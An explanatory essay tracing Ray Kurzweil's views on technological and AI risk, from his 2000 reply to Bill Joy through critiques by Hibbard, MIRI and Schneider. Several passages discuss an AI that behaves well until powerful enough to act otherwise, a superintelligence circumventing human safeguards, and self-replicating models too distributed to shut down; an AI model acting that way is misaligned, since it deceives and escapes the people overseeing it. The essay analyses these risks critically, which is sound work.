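# Ray Kurzweil's views on AI risk, from the Bill Joy debate to the 2023 pause letter

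## What does Kurzweil mean by "promise and peril," and how did he answer Bill Joy?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author best known for his forecasts about artificial intelligence. In 1976 he presented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and he later developed music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. He published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and a sequel to it, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, by 2029. He predicts that the Singularity, his term for the point at which humans who have merged with AI have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold, will come in 2045. Google hired him in December 2012. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, still called him a Google researcher in September,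 when he also became an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to link brains to computers with inhaled nanoparticles. Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) listed only the Subsense post, but there is no public report that he has left Google.

By "promise and peril," Kurzweil means that the benefits and dangers of technology in general come from the same capabilities, so nobody can keep the benefits and discard the dangers. For example, a laboratory that can re-engineer a virus to treat a disease can also re-engineer one to cause it. He has made this argument mostly about genetics, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics, or GNR. By robotics he mainly means AI at or above the human level, which he called "strong AI" in 2005 and later writers call AGI. The most extreme peril is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or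 of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Kurzweil worked out his position in 2000 in an argument with Bill Joy, a computer scientist he had helped to alarm.

### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

In the autumn of 1998 Kurzweil and Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, both spoke at a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. In the hotel bar afterwards, Joy listened to Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle over whether people would one day fuse with robots. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he took it seriously now because he respected Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming *Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the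 Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It described people so dependent on machines that turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, builds its case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. To make an atomic bomb, a country needed scarce raw materials, closely guarded information and large installations. Joy thought GNR weapons would require little beyond knowledge, so small groups or individuals could make them. He also thought they would copy themselves, writing that "a bomb is blown up only once", whereas one robot can become many. He added that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing GNR for profit, with no clear line between civil and military work. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030,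 and thought it a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave them up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. He admitted that verification would be hard, because inspectors would have to enter commercial laboratories and computer networks on a scale nobody had tried, sacrificing some privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would also have to be ready to blow the whistle on their employers.

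Joy also considered and rejected technological defences. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy argued that such a shield could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar problems and would not be ready in time.

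Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less about the size of the danger than their reputations suggest. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through," though Kurzweil noted that people had always accused him of optimism. Taken literally, that estimate allows for a chance of failure just under one half. Joy cited it alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent.

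The essay drew attention because of its author, whom Markoff (2000) described as "an unlikely prophet" breaking with a self-congratulatory industry. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, granted that self-replication posed a profound challenge but accused technological prophets of tunnel vision, saying they follow the technology and lose sight of the society that shapes it. Joy and Kurzweil both took part in a Stanford symposium in April 2000, described in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, and appeared together again on the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001).

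### The reply of October 2000

Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy in *Promise and Peril*, published in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* on October 23. He began by agreeing with Joy. He wrote that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible.

Kurzweil thought those sceptics were wrong about speed. They expected change to continue at today's pace, while he held that the pace itself grows exponentially, a pattern he named the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that the pace doubles about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of change at the current rate. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The argument depends on the doubling, which Kurzweil inferred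 from trends in fields such as computing and miniaturisation and then extended to technology as a whole. If he was right, Joy's dangers were decades rather than centuries away.

Kurzweil then turned to the benefits, asking whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. He granted that people of two centuries ago would think it mad to live beside today's nuclear arsenals. But he doubted that many people in 2000 would trade places with them, since most of those lives were short and full of disease. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to abandon biotechnology because of ordinary accidents, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction. Delaying a cure by twenty years would be terrible for those who die waiting, but it would still help later patients, whereas extinction would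 prevent every later cure as well.

Kurzweil next argued that competition makes it imperative to go on, and that relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations." Joy did not dispute this pressure but counted it among the dangers. Kurzweil's argument works best against a country or company that stops alone. It has much less force against the verified agreement Joy wanted, under which rivals would stop too, though it does show how strongly each party would be tempted to cheat.

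Kurzweil relied most on the claim that a broad ban would push research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Joy's own premises give this some support, since inspectors have little to look for if a weapon needs no large plant or rare material. Joy's favourite precedent, the 1972 convention, also has a mixed record, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. But Kurzweil did not ask how much slower a hidden field would move without open publication, ordinary funding or most of its recruits. His argument also fits some technologies better than others. A pathogen may need only a small laboratory, but training the strongest AI models of 2026 takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

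Kurzweil did not reject relinquishment altogether. The question for him was "at what level." Kaczynski wanted to renounce all modern technology. Kurzweil took Joy to want whole fields abandoned, nanotechnology among them, although Joy's own phrases ("certain kinds of knowledge") are vaguer than that. His alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up specific dangerous steps and keeps the field going. He wrote that if he and Joy disagreed, it was over granularity. (The question of how much to stop returned in 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause.)

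His examples came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that engineers should not build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid replicators that carry their own instructions. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture," each machine must fetch the code for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying. Living cells each carry their own DNA and cannot work this way, so Kurzweil concluded that nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect. He offered no comparable rule for AI. He raised Joy's question of whether robots smarter than people would stay reliably friendly, but did not return to it until the risks chapter of his 2005 book.

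Kurzweil's claim that technology's benefits and dangers are "deeply entangled" is in tension with fine-grained relinquishment, which tries to remove some of the dangers. To support the claim, he quoted Kaczynski, who had written that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. The two ideas are compatible only if benefits and dangers are entangled across whole fields but less so in particular designs. That is plausible for Merkle's server, since a nanomachine without its own instructions could presumably do much the same useful work. Other technologies have to be judged case by case.

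Max More, a philosopher who also opposed Joy, accepted in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that fine-grained rules would reduce accidents among people willing to follow them, but he expected reckless or malevolent developers to refuse even those. So the underground argument counts against Kurzweil's remedy as well as Joy's. More proposed speeding up advanced technology in open societies so that they would have the best defences. Kurzweil also wanted more than voluntary restraint. He called for regulators, technology-specific "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The surveillance would strain privacy, as he acknowledged, and so would Joy's inspections.

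Kurzweil also thought people come round to his view in three stages. They first feel awe at what a new technology could do about age-old problems, then dread at its dangers. Finally, he hoped, they see the need for "a careful course that can realize the promise while managing the peril." This account implies that Joy was stuck in the second stage. It seems a fair description of how people react, but it doesn't show that a careful course exists for every technology, which is what Joy doubted.

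### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil cited the computer virus, a self-replicating entity that had not existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences can keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, he wrote, an "immune system" evolved in response and proved largely effective. He estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, but did not show how he arrived at the figure.

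Joy had anticipated the comparison with computer viruses. Drawing on 25 years of work on computer networks, he wrote that replication there can at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, while GNR replicators could do damage in the physical world. Kurzweil accepted the difference but argued that it supported his case. He said that because computer viruses seldom kill anyone, more people feel free to release them and society makes only a relaxed effort to stop them, whereas the response to a lethal replicator would be "vastly more intense."

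The analogy holds for the general pattern of attack and defence. Many firms and researchers defended the world's computers without an overall design, finding weaknesses and releasing fixes, and the network survived even though attackers usually moved first. Kurzweil is probably also right about motives, since people guard more carefully against things that can kill them.

The comparison with computer viruses fails because security engineers survived every outbreak and could restore backups, study the virus and improve their defenses. A pathogen able to kill most of humanity might allow no second try, and even an intense response could begin too late if it began after the pathogen's release. A software update can also reach millions of machines within hours, but nobody can update human bodies that way. Kurzweil's percentage averages over many small incidents, while existential risk concerns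 the single worst one. A low average loss so far is very little evidence of how bad that incident could be.

The comparison is closer for AI in one way, because a self-copying AI system is software, and network defenders can use their existing tools against it. But unlike an ordinary virus, an AI system might be able to study those tools and plan a way around them. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes an October 2026 warning from the AI company Anthropic that small AI models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens, and would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off. Such models would lack the safeguard that Merkle's server provides.

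Kurzweil's reply also did not answer Joy's autoimmune objection. Three years later he was still confident that defences would grow along with the dangers. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he told *CIO* magazine, in remarks that the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) reproduces. The record of computer viruses gives only modest grounds for expecting defences to win that race.

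### Where he sided with Joy

Kurzweil criticised people who dismissed the dangers as strongly as he criticised relinquishment. Michael Dertouzos, who worked at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, had criticised Joy in a magazine column, arguing that reason alone is a poor guide to where technology will go. In the exchange that followed, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil agreed with him in opposing relinquishment but called his scepticism shortsighted. Kurzweil argued that technology can be dangerous without reaching human intelligence, and that software viruses already replicate without being clever. He also criticised Gilder, the host of the 1998 conference, and Gilder's co-author Richard Vigilante, who opposed Joy's remedy but doubted that the dangers were real.

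Dertouzos answered that exponential growth does not extend to the people who use the machines, whose needs have hardly changed in thousands of years. He wrote that the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people and stays fairly constant. Even if that is so, a constant share of malicious people becomes more dangerous when each of them can do more harm, which is what worried both Joy and Kurzweil. Dertouzos was more convincing about forecasting. Kurzweil had cited a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner, but self-replicating nanobots still do not exist in 2026.

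Kurzweil and Joy agreed most clearly in October 2005. Government and university scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days, Kurzweil demanded that the government take it down (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’*, 2005). He and Joy then wrote a column for the *New York Times*. Its original wording, preserved by Boing Boing (2005), included the sentence "The genome is essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction."

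In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) argued that publishing the virus's genome was more dangerous than releasing the plans for an atomic bomb. A bomb-maker with perfect plans still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with the genome could try to synthesise the virus or, more easily, modify an ordinary flu virus with the eight published genes. They also estimated that an atomic bomb in a modern city could kill up to a million people, while a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions or more.

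Kurzweil and Joy's proposal applied fine-grained relinquishment to a real case. Scientists could keep studying influenza and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may help to explain the virus's virulence, but would share the exact sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. Both men had made concessions. Joy, who in 2000 had called GNR technologies too powerful to shield against, now wanted "more stones on the defensive side of the scale," and Kurzweil was asking scientists to keep a piece of knowledge from the public.

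The approach also depends on institutions recognising the dangerous step before it happens. In this case, the journal *Science* required the full sequence to be deposited as a condition of publication. Defenders of that decision said that the work would help researchers around the world detect and resist future pandemics, so people disagreed about where the useful finding ended and the dangerous recipe began. The step also could not be reversed, and Kurzweil and Joy admitted that calling for the genome to be "un-published" was like trying to gather horses back into the barn. No known attack with a reconstructed 1918 virus has followed, which is mildly reassuring, though the reason may be the difficulty of the laboratory work more than any safeguard. When Kurzweil reissued the column in December 2020, during another pandemic, he wrote that the issue was just as important as it had been fifteen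 years earlier.

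## What did The Singularity Is Near say about the danger from AI?

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) set out the thinking behind the influenza column a few weeks before the column appeared. Much of its 36-page Chapter 8, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR," repeats his case against relinquishment. The rest describes the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and strong AI and proposes defences. Kurzweil described the defences for genetics and nanotechnology in detail, but gave only a few paragraphs to those for AI, which he thought the gravest danger. Those paragraphs depend heavily on the idea that people will merge with AI.

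### The dangers and defences in chapter 8

Kurzweil took the term "existential risk" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reviewed the possible ones. He thought nuclear arsenals were still a grave concern, but doubted that a particle accelerator would set off a runaway chain reaction, and expected future technology to destroy any dangerous asteroid before it hit. He also considered whether the world is a simulation that its operators might switch off, and suggested that people could best protect themselves by staying interesting. His main worry was GNR.

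In genetics, Kurzweil feared an engineered virus that would spread easily, kill nearly everyone it infected and incubate long enough for carriers to pass it on before anyone noticed. Natural viruses rarely combine these traits. He cited a 2001 Australian experiment in which researchers inadvertently altered the mousepox virus so that the vaccine no longer worked. As defences, he proposed antiviral drugs, random blood testing for unknown pathogens, faster approval of medicines and tens of billions of dollars a year in funding. He also allowed for short, well-defined moratoriums like the one geneticists observed in 1975.

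The SARS outbreak of 2003 encouraged Kurzweil because scientists sequenced the virus in 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV. Covid-19 only partly supported his optimism. He pointed out in la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024) that Moderna had found its vaccine formula in two days. But testing and manufacturing took most of a year, and the disease killed millions.

The main danger from nanotechnology was "gray goo," nanobots that copy themselves without limit and use living things as raw material. By 2005 Kurzweil conceded that the safeguards he had praised in 2000, including Merkle's central server, would prevent accidents but could not stop a determined attacker. People had easily defeated the copy protection on music files, and he expected attackers to defeat these safeguards just as easily. He therefore wanted a technological immune system of defensive nanobots,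 which would eventually have to replicate too.

This time Kurzweil answered Joy's autoimmune objection. He wrote that human immune systems sometimes attack the body too, but nobody would be better off without one. However, evolution perfected the immune system by trial and error over a very long time, and Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks. He seems to have recognized this problem. In an invented dialogue after the chapter, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker makes the defensive nanobots replicate endlessly, and "Ray" answers only that "we'll have to be careful about that."

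### How fast could nanobots destroy the biosphere?

Kurzweil's estimate for gray goo illustrates how he reasons about danger. He took a process that doubles, counted the doublings, and multiplied by the time each one takes.

Kurzweil put the carbon in all living things at about 10^45 atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at about 10^6 atoms. Converting all of that carbon into nanobots would produce 10^45 / 10^6 = 10^39 of them. A single self-replicating nanobot becomes 2^n nanobots after n doublings, and 2^130 is about 1.4 × 10^39, so 130 doublings are enough. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had estimated that one replication would take at least about 100 seconds. At that rate, 130 doublings would take 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

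Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3 × 10^40 atoms, so Kurzweil's figure for living matter is more than 30,000 times too high. Correcting it removes only about 15 doublings, or 25 minutes, and he noted that the result hardly depends on the exact numbers of atoms. The replication time matters much more, and the 100 seconds per copy is only a theoretical figure. If each copy took a day, 130 doublings would take more than four months.

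Kurzweil expected nanobots spreading from a single point to take weeks, not hours, to circle the globe, because they are tiny and travel slowly. People would see them coming. He worried more about a two-phase attack. Nanobots would first spread quietly around the world, using only one carbon atom in every 10^15. Then, at some trigger, they would all start replicating where they were. Fifty doublings, at about 100 seconds each, would multiply their population by about 10^15 in some 5,000 seconds, which Kurzweil rounded to ninety minutes. Seventeen minutes before the end, they would still have consumed only about a thousandth of the biosphere, so it would be far too late to start designing a defence once the damage was visible.

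In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book on human enhancement, the historian Michael Bess objects to Kurzweil's exponential reasoning in general. He points out that even a nuclear chain reaction stops doubling once it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Nanobots might likewise run short of energy or a trace element long before the 130th doubling. That is a good reason to distrust the three-and-a-half-hour figure, but a much smaller outbreak could still be a catastrophe.

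### Why the defences stop at AI

Kurzweil expected each technology to supply the defence against the one before it. He thought nanobots would end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s by destroying them, and strong AI would then deal with hostile nanobots. On a question-and-answer page he wrote for *The Singularity Is Near*, an imaginary interviewer asks what will protect people from a pathological AI. Kurzweil replies that it "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI." The interviewer compares this to the story of a world resting on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil answers that the more intelligent civilisation has generally prevailed in history, but this offers people no protection if the hostile side is the more intelligent one.

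The sequence also depends on the technologies arriving in the right order. By late 2026, AI has advanced much further than nanotechnology, so people face increasingly capable AI while the nanobots that were supposed to end the danger from viruses do not exist.

In a talk published in a Terasem journal, Kurzweil (2006) called unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge" because a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. A safeguard like Merkle's server can restrain a nanobot, which is too simple to find a way round it, but a strong AI could find one. In The Singularity Is Near, he concluded that no purely technical strategy could work, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence devises.

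Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, had been studying how to design a "friendly AI" that would keep its concern for people while rewriting its own code. He warned that designers had to get the design right the first time, because nobody could recall a self-improving AI. Kurzweil thought such work was useful for discussion, but in 2005 he saw no feasible way to guarantee that an AI would hold human values.

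He relied instead on "an open free-market system," in which AI would develop in small steps and each step would have to win acceptance from buyers. He thought secret government programmes, along with the underground development he considered inevitable, would be more dangerous. Markets remove products that visibly hurt their buyers, but they are much worse at dealing with harm that falls on others or appears only after everyone depends on the product. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise would keep winning buyers' acceptance until then. Kurzweil called his argument subtle, but he did not explain how buyers would detect such a system.

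Kurzweil also proposed fostering liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society today, so that future AI would inherit these values. He acknowledged that this proposal was vague.

### "Because it will be us"

Kurzweil's main reason for hope was that AI would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and would therefore "reflect our values because it will be us." The argument can be set out like this:

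1. Many groups within human society are creating strong AI, step by step.
2. People will build it into their infrastructure and then into their own bodies and brains, until no clear line separates AI from humanity.
3. An intelligence that grows out of a society and becomes part of its members will share that society's values.
4. Therefore strong AI will reflect human values.

The third premise combines a claim about AI's origin with a claim about its future. AI does come from human society, but so do many things that don't share anyone's values. The claim about its future is more promising, because a war between people and AI makes little sense if the AI is part of the people. But a part can still destroy the whole, as in cancer, which consists of the patient's own cells and which Kurzweil compared with runaway nanobots.

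He has repeated the argument for two decades with changes of emphasis. In the 2006 talk he said that AI was not "an alien invasion," and admitted that relying on society's values was not foolproof. He made the same admission in a public interview in 2017, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. When an audience member from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked what technologists should do about existential risk, Kurzweil said there was no "little subroutine" that would keep an AI benign. He said the best strategy was to avoid a situation in which an entity more powerful than people was out to destroy them, and the next best was to have a still more intelligent AI on humanity's side.

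The audience laughed, but Kurzweil had given the same answer in 2005, and it has the same gap. The smarter AI has to be friendly, but building a reliably friendly superintelligence is the original problem, and anyone who hasn't solved it may be building a second enemy. Kurzweil seems to recognise at least part of this difficulty. A summary line above his *TIME* essay, *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), warns that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used to mount one. The best case for his fallback is that many friendly systems, built earlier and working together, might contain one hostile system that was not far ahead of them.

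Discussing his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, with la Repubblica, Kurzweil said that AI "comes from within us and will reflect our humanity," but also that people should prepare by developing it in line with their values. The following year, in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he said that AI "is not coming to us from Mars" and that "we must train AI to mirror human reasoning." In 2005 he had mostly predicted that shared values would follow from the merger, but by 2025 he was also saying that developers had to bring them about. His later position is more realistic but somewhat less comforting, because developers can fail. In remarks that Fortune published in November 2026, he returned to the older theme, saying that AI "did not come from Mars" and that creating it is a way for people to expand who they are.

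Kurzweil's own dates create a problem for the second premise. He expects AGI by 2029, but he told a questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations that nanobots would connect brains to the cloud by 2035, not 2030. That leaves about six years in which AI is at least as capable as people but not yet part of them. If machine intelligence doubles every year, as he wrote in 2005, it would grow 64-fold in that time. He can reply that the merger has already begun, since he calls smartphones "brain extenders" and thinks it arbitrary whether a device sits inside or outside the body. But if carrying a phone counts as merging, merging does little to ensure shared values. A phone's makers design it to serve its owner, but they can also design it to serve themselves.

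### Hibbard's review

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard saw several of these weaknesses within weeks of the book's publication. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) called the book good but said it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that the section headed "... and Dangers" has scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

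Kurzweil could fairly answer that he did not play down the danger, since he called unfriendly AI an "even more compelling existential risk" than nanobots. He could add that nobody can predict in detail what a much greater intelligence would do, just as a chess beginner can't guess a grandmaster's moves but can still be confident of losing. But the ninety-minute attack lets readers see that a nanobot defence must be ready in advance. Without even a rough scenario for AI, they cannot judge whether free markets and good values would help.

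Hibbard answered the claim that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to get AI first, and everyone else to get it later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. He thought that without regulation, the gap in intelligence between some people and others could become larger than the gap between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. He also pointed out that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too.

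Kurzweil's answer to unequal access is that prices fall. New technologies start out expensive and unreliable, then become almost free as they improve. He predicted that the delay between rich and poor people getting a new technology would shrink from about ten years to two or three. Mobile phones have followed this pattern. But even a short delay could matter with machine intelligence, because if capability doubles every year, someone three years ahead has eight times the capability of everyone else and might use it to stay ahead.

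Falling prices also don't settle what happens when people want incompatible things. In the interview that Fortune excerpted in 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked, "aligned to whose values?" Kurzweil had already acknowledged this problem in the last sentence of his chapter, where he referred to "an apparent lack of consensus" about human values. Bess adds that Kurzweil's vision lacks "a sense of the tragic," given what people did at Auschwitz and Hiroshima. An AI that reflected human values would reflect some terrible ones. Kurzweil replies that violence has declined and democracy has spread over the long run. That gives some reason for optimism about the average person, but less about the worst person who might control a very powerful system.

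Hibbard also accused Kurzweil of inconsistency, because he wanted open markets for AI while the column he wrote with Joy asked scientists to withhold the 1918 influenza genome. Hibbard described this as a preference for secret government programmes, which overstates it, since the column would still have let trusted scientists share the sequence. Kurzweil could also have replied that a genome is a particular recipe that few people need, whereas AI in 2005 was a broad field with many uses and no such recipe to hide. That answer was good then but is weaker now that a developer can put a trained model in a file and choose whether to release it. Kurzweil moved some way towards Hibbard's view in 2024, when he told la Repubblica that he worried about small language models that people develop "without adequate controls" and that others might misuse.

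Hibbard's best objection was to Kurzweil's claim that no technical strategy can work. He agreed that a greater intelligence can get around a barrier, but said designers might build it so that it does not want to. Kurzweil's argument covers only measures that an AI has a motive to defeat. A parent could easily leave a child behind, for example, but usually doesn't want to, so no barrier is needed. Hibbard proposed that AIs with suitable values should help to detect and eliminate those without them. This resembles Kurzweil's reliance on smarter AI, but Hibbard put the work on motives first.

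### Can developers choose an AI's goals?

Hibbard's proposal works only if developers can give an AI the motives they intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks they currently cannot. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected result of building it with anything like present methods.

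The worry comes from how companies make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, without writing down its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. The differences might appear only later, when the system meets new situations or has enough power to act as it likes. If so, the third premise of Kurzweil's argument fails, because human society could produce AI entirely through its own efforts and still end up with something that doesn't care about people.

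Kurzweil's best reply is that modern AI learns largely from people. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that an AI needs a huge number of examples and that the best way to get them is often to learn from humans, even though it also picks up their biases. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they reproduce human concepts and moral judgments far better than many people expected in 2005. This makes their goals less likely to be completely alien, but they could still understand human values without acting on them.

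The reply also weakens as AI learns more from its own trial and error. In the same 2017 interview, Kurzweil named AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as an exception to learning from people. MIRI uses the same program to show how quickly AI can pass human ability. In three days, it went from knowing nothing about Go to beating every human player, without seeing any human games. It did not need human ideas about how to play, and a system that learned to act in the wider world in a similar way might have little need for human values.

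MIRI and Kurzweil both think that AI will not stop at the human level, and both doubt that people could control a hostile superintelligence. They differ over what happens by default. Kurzweil's older view is that AI will share human values because it is part of humanity. His newer view, that people must train AI to share their values, counts against the older one and makes AI safety the engineering problem that MIRI describes. MIRI has not shown that the problem cannot be solved, and its prediction of extinction is far more confident than the uncertainty about training alone would justify. But Kurzweil needs developers to solve it before people merge with AI, and by his own account AI will already have reached human level by then.

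### Would the merged person still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem, which would remain even if the merger happened on time and the AI had excellent values. In the passage that Fortune printed beside Kurzweil's remarks, she grants for the sake of argument that microchips could replace parts of the brain without ending consciousness. But she warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you," so people might unknowingly end their lives by enhancing themselves.

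If Schneider is right, the "us" in "it will be us" might refer to successors. Human values could survive in them even if every person who merged had died. Kurzweil's argument would then show how something descended from humanity could flourish, but he presents merging as a way for people now alive to survive.

Kurzweil answers in part that humans are by definition the species that goes beyond its limitations. This may explain why the successors would count as human, but it does not show that any of them would be the same person as before. A child is as human as its parents but is a different person. Kurzweil's view of consciousness does not settle whether the person would be the same either. According to the Cato Institute's *Book Review*, the 2024 book treats consciousness as a fundamental force that complex information processing can awaken, in silicon as well as in a brain. On that view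 the merged mind could be conscious, which Schneider had already granted.

Kurzweil's argument is stronger when he appeals to gradual change. People survive the replacement of most of the material in their bodies, and an eighty-year-old is the same person she was as a child, despite sharing few of the child's thoughts. If what matters is a pattern that continues from day to day, a merger in many small steps might preserve it. But enhancement could alter the pattern itself. Kurzweil expects it to multiply intelligence about a millionfold, a much larger change than growing old. Philosophers have no agreed test for how much change a person can survive.

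This uncertainty matters for AI risk because some people would reasonably refuse to merge. Kurzweil expects few refusals, and told la Repubblica that those who balk at the idea are the same people who once thought they would never use a smartphone. But anyone who refused would live alongside minds far more intelligent than their own without being part of them, so the claim that AI "will be us" would be false for them.

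## Which safeguards has he supported since 2014?

Kurzweil returned to the dangers of AI in December 2014 with *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for TIME. He was responding to Stephen Hawking, who had recently warned that AI could threaten civilisation once it surpassed human intelligence, and to Elon Musk, who had voiced similar fears. Kurzweil accepted that AI might become an existential threat but wrote that it would not be the first, recalling how he sat under his school desk during civil-defence drills in the 1950s.

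Kurzweil wrote that in films one or two groups fight for control of "the AI," whereas real AI was already in "1 billion or 2 billion hands." He added that a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the President of the United States had twenty years earlier. He may be right about access, but the child does not control the system. The company that runs it can change it or switch it off, and a fault in it can affect every user at once.

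Kurzweil expected groups of people enhanced by AI to continue to have conflicts, but he took comfort from the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined. By Pinker's figures, the rate of death in war is hundreds of times lower than it was six centuries ago. Even if those figures are right, they measure violence between people, so they are not evidence against Hawking's worry about what AI might do.

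Kurzweil's more practical argument drew on biotechnology, which he thought was perhaps two decades ahead of AI. Biotechnologists had drawn up safety guidelines in 1975, and he wrote that these had "worked very well," with no significant problems in 39 years.

### The 1975 guidelines on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might become new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the experiments. The following February an international group, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms.

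*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work could go ahead, provided that scientists planned containment into each experiment and matched its strength to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four containment levels, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they entered through air locks, showered on the way out, and burned or filtered the exhaust air from their cabinets. Riskier experiments also needed a biological barrier, such as bacteria too fragile to survive outside the laboratory. The group deferred a few experiments altogether, among them cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. This approach is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which is probably why the precedent appealed to him.

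The conference led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) explains that every institution taking NIH money had to follow them. Private companies followed them voluntarily.

The safety record does seem to be as good as Kurzweil said. Paul Berg, who chaired the organising committee, wrote that researchers had worked since 1975 without any major reported incidents, according to Quartz. That could be because the guidelines prevented accidents or because there was little danger in the first place. Imperiale and Casadevall call the episode a remarkable success, yet they also think the early fears of Frankenstein-type microbes were greatly overstated. *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper on AI and genomics, is harsher, arguing that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a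 decade as competition grew. If accidents stayed rare after the rules loosened, the rules probably deserve only part of the credit.

Self-government was also less smooth than Kurzweil's summary suggests. Berg recalled that the scientists had feared public debate would bring crippling restrictions on their field (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Legislators took an interest anyway. By 1977 Berg was calling the exercise "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response" (Distillations).

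Katja Grace wrote a case study of the 1975 conference, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists some of the similarities she found with worries about AI. In both cases the risks were fairly new and came from a new technology, and the reasoning about them was complicated.

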